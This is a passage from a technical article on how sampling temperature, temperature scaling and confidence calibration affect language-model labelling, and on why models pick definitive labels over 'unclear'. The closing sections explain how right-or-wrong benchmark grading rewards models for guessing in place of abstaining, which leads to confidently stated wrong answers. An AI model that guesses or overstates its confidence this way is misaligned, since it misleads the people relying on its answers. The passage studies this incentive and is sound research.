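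Two of the five temperatures are well above 1, where breakdowns are common, and Kabir and colleagues do not report how many replies were unreadable. Breakdowns are less likely to explain a loss of accuracy between 0.1 and 0.7. In the published examples, the fine-tuned models give the label before the reason, so there is little text before the label that could go wrong. A flat label distribution would better explain a loss in that range, and there would then be good reason to use a low temperature with these classifiers. Kabir and colleagues did not publish the label probabilities needed to check this.

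Someone who sees accuracy drop at T = 1 can check for both causes. If unreadable replies account for the drop, the output is breaking down. If the replies are readable and the extra errors fall on items where repeated runs disagree, the model's probabilities are spread over several labels, and a lower temperature will recover some of the accuracy.

### Combining eight runs

The experiments so far scored each reply separately. Lail and Markham (2026), both of Composo AI, measured how accurate several runs are when combined in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They had GPT-5.4 grade four answers to each of about 1,750 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The model's reasoning mode was off, but the prompt asked for a short explanation before the grade. A judgment counted as right only if the best answer alone got the highest grade, so a tie for the highest grade counted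 as an error.

With a single run, the model was right 71% to 73% of the time at all four temperatures tested, from 0 to 1. Averaging the grades from eight runs raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at T = 0, and from 71.7% to 81.5% at T = 1. Averaging helped more at T = 1 because the runs differ more in their explanations and grades, so their average gives a better estimate of the model's mean grade than an average of near-identical runs.

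Much of the gain may come from the way Lail and Markham scored ties. At T = 1, averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of judgments to 4.5%. If these were all ties for first place, the share of outright wrong choices rose from 7.9% to 14.0%, and all the improvement came from judgments that had been ties. Breaking the single-run ties by a coin toss would have given up to 82% accuracy, if each tie was between the best answer and one other.

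The result is therefore a poor guide to labelling claims as "true" or "false", because there is no tie to break when the model gives a single label. Repeated runs can still help with this task, but mainly when the model writes an explanation before the label.

Eight runs also cost five times as much as one, though three were enough to reach 78.4%. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the model what to look for, such as factual errors or sound mathematical steps, was cheaper. At T = 1, it raised single-run accuracy by three points and the cost by about a tenth.

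### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Averaging eight runs at T = 0 gave a gain of 4.6 points, so GPT-5.4's grades must have varied between runs even with greedy decoding. Wen and colleagues found much less variation with simple yes-or-no labels. Over five runs at T = 0, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, or about two messages in a thousand.

Lail and Markham suggest rounding is the likely cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

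A logit is the result of many such additions. Graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models, split the sums into parts and work on them in parallel. The split can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine processes together (the batch size), so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits when the machine is busier. La Rosa's server handled up to eight requests at once, and La Rosa notes that its runs were not exactly reproducible, even with a record of every seed (the number that makes random draws repeatable). A seed can't remove these differences because they arise before any token is drawn. La Rosa also cites a comparison of five programs for running models, in which the same models got different benchmark scores even with greedy decoding.

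The differences in the logits are tiny and only matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding is very unlikely to close the 0.8 gap between "false" and "true" for the bridge at Arnfeld. But if "true" has a probability of 0.45 and "unclear" has 0.44, their logits differ by only about 0.02, and the label could change from one run to the next. Long replies are more likely to change because they contain hundreds of tokens, and a switch at one near-tie can change all the text that follows.

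An operator could make the outputs identical across runs by fixing the order of the additions. That would help researchers reproduce a result, but it would not make the labels more accurate, since rounding doesn't favour the right label. Researchers would also lose a useful warning, because disagreement between runs at T = 0 shows that the decision was close.

### Can users still choose the temperature?

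In early 2024, users could set the temperature on most leading models. Renze and Guven considered only models with an adjustable temperature, and could still choose from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's recent Claude models, have since made the setting less widely available. The restriction may depend on whether the model is reasoning. Lail and Markham varied the temperature of GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, and the setting evidently worked, because the gain from averaging grew with the temperature.

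The temperature listed in a paper's methods section may not be the one the model used. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for the models they reached through a company's service, including GPT-5.5, the model in Akimitsu's gateway example. Their comparison of T = 0 and T = 1 avoids this problem because it used open models, where the researcher controls the decoder.

Researchers who don't set the temperature themselves may end up using different values, because defaults differ between models and programs. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 1.0 in the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces. The default was 0.6 in the settings file of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Mistral recommended 0.15 for some of its models. Defaults can also change between versions. Renze and Guven report that OpenAI raised its default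 from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining why.

### Temperature among the other settings

*Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared many of the choices a researcher makes when labelling text, including the model, the prompt's wording, the number of examples in it and the temperature. Twelve open models, run at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, classified sentences from scientific papers by why they cited another work: for background, for a method or to compare results.

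Temperature had no significant association with the models' scores (p = 0.230), but the number of examples, the general instructions and the format of the question each did have one (p < 0.001 for each). Of the 89 configurations in the top 5%, 83 presented the labels as a multiple-choice question. Of the same 89, 54 used a temperature of 0 or 0.2, only slightly more than the 45 or so expected from an even split. With the best model and a fixed prompt, accuracy was 80.5% at T = 0 and 80.7% at T = 1.

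On a second data set with six possible labels, the same model and prompt scored 65.5% at T = 0 and 66.9% at T = 1. The percentages imply a test set of 139 citations, so the difference is two citations. A researcher who tried both settings and reported only the better one could present this difference as a benefit of the higher temperature.

The more configurations a researcher tries, the more luck inflates the best score. Lail and Markham tested a formula for combining grades from a large and a small model. It reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out examples, slightly below the 81.5% from simply averaging the large model's grades. There were only about 340 held-out examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Kabir and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, with no separate data for choosing a temperature. If they chose 0.1 based on test results,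 their reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

When the labels are used in further research, trying several configurations can bias the findings as well as inflate the accuracy figure. Two configurations can be equally accurate overall but make their errors on different texts, for example one on pitches from successful companies and the other on pitches from unsuccessful ones. A researcher who tries both may keep the one that supports the hypothesis, even unintentionally. One safeguard is to choose the temperature and the prompt on a separate labelled sample and fix them before labelling the rest. Lail and Markham similarly committed the extra sentences in their prompts to their code repository before collecting any data.

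## Can temperature correct the model's confidence instead?

A temperature can bring a model's confidence much closer to its accuracy if it is fitted on labelled examples of the same task. This doesn't change which labels the model assigns. A temperature fitted on one task can move confidence further from accuracy on another.

A scaling temperature goes into the same formula as a sampling temperature, but the software then keeps the highest-scoring label instead of drawing one at random, and reports that label's rescaled probability as the confidence. Users can pick any sampling temperature the service allows, whereas a scaling temperature is estimated from data with known answers.

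### Expected calibration error

Fitting a temperature requires a measure of how far confidence is from accuracy. A common one is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the labels into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right labels, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b, N is the total number of labels, c_b is the bin's mean confidence and a_b is its accuracy. Suppose a model labels 100 claims, with these results:

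| Confidence | Labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 65% to 85% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Above 85% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.135. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (81.5%) and its accuracy (68%). If the model were underconfident in one bin, the ECE would be larger than that difference, because ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction.

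Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Rafe and Das use ten bins with equal numbers of labels, while *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little.

### Fitting the temperature

The method, temperature scaling, comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). A researcher sets aside some labelled examples, records the model's logits for them, and computes the rescaled probabilities for many values of T. The researcher then chooses the value with the lowest loss and uses it for all new items. Rafe and Das try 120 values between 0.2 and 20. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives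 to the right label.

Suppose a model labels claims "true" or "false", gives its top label a probability of 0.98 on every claim, and is right 80% of the time. Its two logits differ by ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. A confidence of 80% would need a difference of ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, so the best scaling temperature is 3.89 / 1.39, or about 2.8.

The labelled examples must include some that the model gets wrong. If it got them all right, more confidence would always fit better and the best temperature would approach zero. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Narrow Decision Models* and set limits on the temperature for this reason.

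### GPT-4o's scaling temperature

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for GPT-4o. They took short factual questions, had another model write three wrong answers to each, and asked GPT-4o to choose among the four options. It got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, a temperature of 4.1 gave the lowest ECE, 0.046.

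A temperature of 4.1 is a large correction. The table shows its effect on the top option's probability, assuming the other three options share the rest equally. The last column shows the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead.

| Top option at T = 1 | At T = 4.1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 94% |
| 99% | 57% | 99.997% |
| 99.99% | 80% | over 99.9999% |

GPT-4o's probabilities were already too concentrated, and a lower sampling temperature concentrates them further.

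This doesn't mean GPT-4o should sample at a temperature of 4.1. If the rescaled probabilities for the question in the second row are accurate, always choosing the top option is right 57% of the time. Each of the other three options has about a 14% chance of being right, so drawing an option according to these probabilities is right only 39% of the time (0.57² + 3 × 0.14²).

### What scaling leaves unchanged

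Like a sampling temperature, a scaling temperature can't change how an item's labels rank by probability, so it left GPT-4o's accuracy at 63.7% and can't turn a "true" into an "unclear". It can still lower the confidence in a "true" enough for a program to send the claim to a person.

With two labels, scaling also preserves the order of the items by confidence, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits and scaling divides every difference by the same number. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, therefore stays the same.

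Kumaran and colleagues state that this also holds for their four-option questions. But with more than two options the order can change, as it did in the earlier example of two images with four classes.

When there are two possible labels, temperature scaling doesn't change which 100 items have the least confident labels, so it doesn't help a team that only has time to check those. But it may greatly change which items fall below 80% confidence, and therefore how much a team using that cutoff has to check.

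### Where the overconfidence comes from

Much of the overconfidence arises when developers turn the model into an assistant, after its initial training on large amounts of text. One method they use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce the kind of replies people prefer when they compare several. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained this way looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature, as Moon (2026) recounts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

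Moon measured the effect in open models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from four training recipes: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each recipe, Moon gave 500 multiple-choice questions to a version trained on example replies and to a later version also trained with preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Moon calculated overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy.

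Overconfidence rose in all four recipes, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed (−0.005). For a model that was right 60% of the time, a change of this size would raise average confidence from 70% to about 79%.

The best scaling temperature also rose in every recipe. Once Moon had rescaled both versions, their calibration errors differed by at most 0.015 and their AUROCs by at most 0.016. Preference optimization had therefore mostly stretched the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a single temperature per model could largely undo this. However, the four recipes are not independent, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 use nearly the same one and the preference data came from only two sources. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

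Antunes and colleagues argue that another common training method, which rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is also likely to cause overconfidence. Suppose that "true" is right for 70% of a certain kind of claim, and the model answers "true" with probability q. Its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, is lowest on average at q = 0.7. This calculation doesn't apply directly to preference optimization, which works with comparisons, but preference optimization doesn't reward accurate probabilities either.

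Better rewards may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. Antunes and colleagues trained their own small model with penalties of this kind, but on new multiple-choice questions its confidence still averaged 86.5% while its accuracy was 67.8%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.188 to 0.033.

Overconfidence is also easy to find in recent models. Rafe and Das had Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, assign one of six emotions to each of 492 Reddit comments on which human raters agreed. It was right 57% of the time and its ECE was 0.416, which implies that its average confidence was close to 99%. On an easier task, sorting requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories, it gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of cases. It was right 94% of the time there, so its near-certainty did little harm.

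### When a fitted temperature fails

Some developers fit a temperature once and ship it with the model. Kev-9B, a decision model that returns a probability for each declared option instead of generating text, comes with a temperature of 2.30. On the task with 150 categories, Rafe and Das measured an ECE of 0.051 without this temperature and 0.377 with it. Fitting a new temperature on examples from the task brought the ECE to 0.046. Kev-9B's labels were the same all three times, and 85% of them were right.

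The stored temperature came from data with few options. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1. If there is one other option, a temperature of 2.3 lowers the 0.90 to 0.72. If 149 other options share the remaining 0.10 equally, the same temperature lowers it to 0.13, because their small gains add up. In practice a few of the options take most of the remainder, so the drop is smaller, but Kev-9B still ended up far too unsure of its answers. The stored temperature did reduce the ECE, from 0.295 to 0.138, on four social-science tasks with two to six options.

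The effect of a temperature depends on the model's accuracy as well as the number of options. Antunes and colleagues fitted a temperature on synthetic data and then tested their model on a public set of user requests, with four options each. The temperature raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.123 to 0.232, which means the typical probability of the right label (its geometric mean) fell from 88% to 79%. The model was right on about 96% of these requests, so its high confidence was justified, and the temperature reduced it.

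A single temperature can also fail on the task it was fitted on. Zhang and colleagues fitted temperatures for eight open models on a benchmark of 213 decisions and tested them on decisions left out of the fitting. The ECE fell for seven of the models, in one case from 0.380 to 0.105. For Granite-3.3-8B it rose from 0.270 to 0.301, a change small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single temperature can't help a model that is overconfident on some items and underconfident on others, because it shifts confidence in the same direction on every item.

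More flexible corrections have the same difficulty with new data. Moon used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with a value from a fitted curve that never slopes downwards. The curve, fitted on one set of trivia questions, worked badly on another that included more obscure subjects. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the answers that passed scored worse than giving no answers.

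The safest course is to fit the temperature on the same question and list of labels it will be used for. Zhang and colleagues use 100 to 500 labelled examples for this. Even then, good calibration may be of little use. After refitting, every decision model that Rafe and Das tested had an ECE below 0.04 on the social-science tasks taken together. But on one of those tasks, predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack, the models were right only 51% to 57% of the time. On such a task, a well-calibrated model can do little more than report about 55% confidence in every answer.

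### Confidence stated in words

Temperature scaling needs the label probabilities, which some services don't return. A common substitute is to ask the model to write down its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested this in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and used only eight different confidence values. It gave a confidence of exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

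With so few values, there are few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the others with an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the labels, so a user who needed 98% had to reject another 16% of the labels because the first threshold fell 0.1 points short.

If the service does return token probabilities, they can make the confidence values finer-grained. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit of the written number with the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If a model writes "95" but the first digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, the tens digit averages 8.8 and the confidence becomes 93. This gave 630 different values on the film reviews, and rejecting only 28.1% of the labels was then enough to reach 98% accuracy. But the average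 calibration error over four data sets hardly changed (0.234, against 0.235 for the written numbers).

The next table compares other methods, without a fitted temperature, on the same four data sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, has no figures for token probabilities because the service did not provide them.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-32B: AUROC | Qwen3-32B: ECE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: AUROC | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: ECE |
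|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.494 | 0.225 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.691 | 0.184 |
| Stated confidence, after asking for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.710 | 0.131 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.187 |
| Agreement among four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.579 | 0.266 |

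For Qwen3-32B, random numbers had a lower ECE than every method except asking for two guesses. Random numbers contain no information about which labels are right, as their AUROC shows, so ECE alone is not enough to choose a method. Asking for two guesses gave the best AUROC and ECE for both models, perhaps because the model has to name an alternative before it gives a number.

Stated confidence did better than token probabilities here, but not in every other comparison. Rafe and Das cite work from 2023 in which stated confidence was better calibrated after preference tuning. Their own results for Gemma-4-31B on the emotion task fit this, with an ECE of 0.162 for stated probabilities and 0.416 for token probabilities. For Qwen3.6-27B on a set of office decisions, token probabilities were better calibrated (0.061 against 0.126). In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, token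 probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did.

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can also go wrong. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B this way three times, on about 2,300 trivia questions. In two of the three runs, the trained model gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer. That was much closer to its real accuracy than the very high numbers it had stated before, but a number that almost never changes can't be used to pick out which answers to check. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different values afterward.

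### Agreement among repeated runs

Another substitute is to run the prompt several times and use the share of runs that give the most common label as the measure of confidence. This requires a sampling temperature well above zero, because a low one removes most of the disagreement that reveals doubtful labels. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.70 and "false" 0.30, four runs all give the same label about 25% of the time at T = 1, but 94% of the time at T = 0.2.

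Even at T = 1, agreement between runs was the weakest of the real methods in the table. With two labels, four runs can only give an agreement of 50%, 75% or 100%, and an overconfident model gives 100% most of the time. If its top label has a probability of 0.98, all four runs match in 92% of cases. A scaling temperature can't correct this afterwards, because a label that never appeared has a share of zero and stays at zero at any temperature.

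Agreement can become more useful when the model reasons first. With reasoning on, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's token probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while that of agreement rose from 0.573 to 0.622. This fits the earlier point that reasoning can settle the label before the model writes it. However, reasoning did not make agreement more useful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

All these methods measure confidence against whether a label is right. People read some texts differently from one another, so we can also check whether a model's labels vary on the same texts as people's do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories, including "neutral". Four models labelled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures.

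Inoshita and colleagues measured how evenly the labels for each comment were spread (their entropy), then calculated the rank correlation between people's entropy and the models'. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the comments by entropy gives the same order for the model as for people, and 0 would mean no relationship. They also measured the distance between the two sets of labels, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

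| Model | Correlation at T = 0 | Correlation at T = 1 | Distance at T = 0 | Distance at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.624 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.636 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.114 | 0.210 | 0.547 | 0.454 |

Greedy decoding weakened the correlation in three of the four models but didn't remove it, probably because the prompt allowed several emotions per reply, so a comment's labels could be spread out even when all ten replies were identical. Even at T = 1, the correlation was only about 0.2, so disagreement between a model's runs is a poor guide to which comments people would find ambiguous.

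Temperature scaling barely reduced the distance, for example from 0.558 to 0.546 for GPT-5.4-mini with all its runs combined. Three of the models chose "disapproval" far more often than people did, and a temperature can't correct a preference for one label. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each emotion, reduced GPT-5.4-mini's distance to 0.491. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on human labels from the same collection, had a distance of 0.299 and a correlation of 0.471.

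## Why does "unclear" lose to a definitive label?

People who add "unclear" to a list of labels usually intend it to work as a threshold, so that the model chooses it when neither "true" nor "false" is likely enough. But greedy decoding treats "unclear" as just another label and returns it only if it scores higher than both of the others. A 75% threshold would reject a "true" with a probability of 50%, whereas greedy decoding would still return that "true" if "unclear" were less likely.

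### A threshold and a third label

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to classify an item. Suppose that a right label carries no penalty, a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of d. If the most likely label has a probability p of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to abstain when this is greater than d, which happens when p is below 1 − d. Someone who considers an error four times as bad as an "unclear" sets d to 0.25 and abstains when p is below 75%.

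For the claim that the library at Arnfeld opened in 1962 ("true" 0.50, "unclear" 0.30, "false" 0.20), greedy decoding returns "true". Under Chow's rule with d = 0.25, giving "true" costs 0.50 on average and abstaining costs 0.25, so the rule abstains. (The 0.30 for "unclear" is hard to interpret here, since the library either opened in 1962 or didn't. If one leaves it out, "true" has 0.50 of the remaining 0.70, or 71%, which is still below 75%.)

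The table compares the highest-scoring label with Chow's rule at 75%, leaving "unclear" out of the calculation for the rule.

| "true" | "unclear" | "false" | Share of "true" without "unclear" | Highest-scoring label | Chow's rule at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 71% | "true" | abstain |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 71% | "true" | abstain |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 55% | "unclear" | abstain |
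| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 89% | "unclear" | "true" |

The two methods can disagree in either direction. In the last row, the model abstains even though it gives "true" eight times the probability of "false". With three labels, "true" can win with a probability of 34% if the other two have 33% each. A user can raise the threshold from 75% to 90% without changing the model, but the "unclear" label has no such setting.

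Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which an overconfident model doesn't provide. In principle, a model could learn to score "unclear" highest in exactly the cases where Chow's rule abstains, and the label would then work as users expect. The model would need a consistent meaning for "unclear" and training that rewards using the label that way.

### Three meanings of "unclear"

"Unclear" can mean that the text is ambiguous, that the evidence is insufficient, or that the model does not know. A prompt that lists the three labels without defining them leaves the meaning open, and the correct answer can depend on which meaning is intended. Suppose the prompt gives the claim about the library and a council record that mentions the library but not its opening date. The town archive, which the model can't consult, gives the date as 1958.

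| Meaning of "unclear" | Question to answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The text is ambiguous | Does the claim have several readings that would get different labels? | "false" |
| The evidence is insufficient | Does the council record settle the date? | "unclear" |
| The model does not know | Did the model learn the date in training? | "false" if it did, "unclear" if it didn't |

People can write an answer key for ambiguity and insufficient evidence because both depend only on the texts. Knowledge differs between models, so no single key can mark where every model should abstain for lack of knowledge. If the key labels the claim that the library opened in 1962 "unclear" for insufficient evidence, a model that answers "false" based on its training data is marked wrong, even though the claim is false.

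A definition in the prompt avoids this problem. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) had models search a collection of texts for evidence and then label a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info". Their prompt defines "not enough info" as insufficient evidence to decide whether the claim is true.

Models can do well with one meaning and badly with another. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They sorted the reasons into six groups:

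- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Some models recognised nearly all the questions in a set about things that nobody knows as unanswerable, but almost none of those in MediQ, a set of medical questions. A model may therefore have learned to abstain on certain kinds of question, such as those about the distant future, without learning to check whether the evidence it is given is complete.

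A false premise also makes labels hard to assign. If the claim is "The library reopened in 1972 after the fire" and there was never a fire, one careful coder may choose "false" and another "unclear".

### Competition among wordings

"Unclear" can lose because a model splits the probability of an uncertain answer among several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman et al., 2021) describes this problem for answers in general. Different words for the same thing compete for probability, so a correct answer can score low because its synonyms score well.

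Suppose that a model gives the following probabilities to the possible replies about a claim.

| Reply | Probability | After blocking unlisted replies |
|---|---|---|
| "true" | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| "false" | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| "unclear" | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| "uncertain" | 0.13 | – |
| "cannot determine" | 0.12 | – |

The three abstaining replies have a combined probability of 0.45, more than either definitive label, but greedy decoding returns "true". Constrained decoding doesn't solve this. It blocks "uncertain" and "cannot determine", but divides their probability among the remaining labels in proportion to the probability each already has, so "true" gets the largest share. If the service returns probabilities, software can add up those of the abstaining replies before comparing the total with "true" and "false".

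In this example, temperature changes how often the model abstains, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the replies by probability. If a script converts all three abstaining wordings to "unclear", the model abstains in about 45 of 100 runs at T = 1 and in none at T = 0.

Splitting the probability among many similar definitive labels can also make "unclear" win. If the model gives "angry" 0.25, "annoyed" 0.25, "frustrated" 0.20 and "unclear" 0.30, the reply is "unclear", although the model gives 70% to some form of anger.

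Holtzman and colleagues studied the early OpenAI models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and scored answers that the prompt did not list. Current models follow instructions better and probably put most of their probability on the labels they are offered, which leaves less for synonyms. Lettered options remove the competition between wordings, but a model may be biased toward a particular letter or position.

### Unequal starting probabilities

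A model can be biased towards some labels regardless of the text it is classifying. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 prompts with a few labelled examples and put a placeholder such as "N/A" where the text to classify would go. The model still gave some labels higher probabilities than others. It was biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in ordinary text. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the placeholder.

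Suppose that a model gives "true" 0.50, "false" 0.40 and "unclear" 0.10 for a placeholder. Dividing the library claim's probabilities by these gives 1.0 for "true" (0.50 / 0.50), 0.5 for "false" (0.20 / 0.40) and 3.0 for "unclear" (0.30 / 0.10). Rescaled to add up to one, "unclear" has 0.67 and wins. Before the division, it lost to "true" even though the claim had tripled its probability, because it started at only 0.10.

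This correction is risky when "unclear" is one of the labels, because "unclear" is a sensible reply to a claim that reads "N/A". A model that gives the placeholder 0.60 for "unclear", 0.25 for "true" and 0.15 for "false" may have no unfair preference. The same division would still cut the share of "unclear" for the library claim from 30% to 13%. A safer baseline is the average label distribution over many real claims, if the true mix of labels is roughly known.

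Models' confidence can also be lower, and a less reliable sign of accuracy, for "not enough info" than for definitive labels. He et al. recorded how confident two model families, Qwen and Llama, were in the labels they gave after searching and reasoning. The models were very confident in most labels, but less confident overall in "not enough info". "Support" and "refute" labels were right more often when confidence was above 0.95 than when it was below 0.85, whereas "not enough info" labels given with higher confidence were right less often.

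One plausible reason is that a model can point to a passage that supports or refutes a claim, but has to infer "not enough info" from failing to find one. The models could search at most three times, and another search might have changed the result. A label with a smaller lead is also easier to overtake. However, He and colleagues measured only the labels that won, so their data don't show how often "not enough info" narrowly lost. In their data, the less confident "not enough info" labels were more accurate, so a program should not keep only the most confident ones.

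### How pretraining teaches a model to guess

Wording and starting probabilities can decide between labels that are nearly tied, but training determines how much probability "unclear" gets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the initial training on text and the later stages favour guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

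During pretraining (initial training), a model learns to predict text, including how often people admit that they don't know something. Suppose 10% of written replies to questions about when a library opened are "I don't know". A model that fits this text well but has never seen when Arnfeld's library opened will say "I don't know" about 10% of the time and spread the other 90% over plausible years. The 10% rate comes from how often the writers lacked an answer, which has little to do with whether the model has one.

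Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text has no errors and contains many admissions of ignorance.

The result is much weaker for "true" and "false". The bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of possible wrong answers grows. The term is negligible for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, but a true-or-false claim has only one, which makes the term so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't include the option to abstain.

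### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

The argument about later training is easier to apply to labels. Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Abstaining always earns zero, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining, even if that chance is 1%.

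A penalty for errors changes this. If each error deducts L points, a guess scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table shows four ways of grading the library claim, assuming "true" really has a 50% chance of being right.

| Grading | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Average score for "true" | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | "true" |
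| An error costs 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | equal |
| An error costs 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | abstain |
| Abstaining earns 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | abstain |

The last two rows both set the threshold at 75% and are Chow's rule with d = 0.25 on a different scale. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the published version.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses another equivalent scale, on which abstaining scores zero and answering scores p minus the threshold on average.

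Kalai and colleagues assume that abstaining never earns a point under right-or-wrong grading. This fits a test set in which every claim is either true or false. In other data sets, the answer key marks some claims "unclear", so a model can earn a point by choosing that label. Suppose the library claim comes from such a set and the model's probabilities match the chance of each entry in the key. The average score is 0.50 for "true", 0.30 for "unclear" and 0.20 for "false", so the best reply is again "true". Right-or-wrong grading with three labels rewards choosing the most probable label, and a model that used a 75% threshold would score lower.

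Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it lower than an answer with factual errors. They also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

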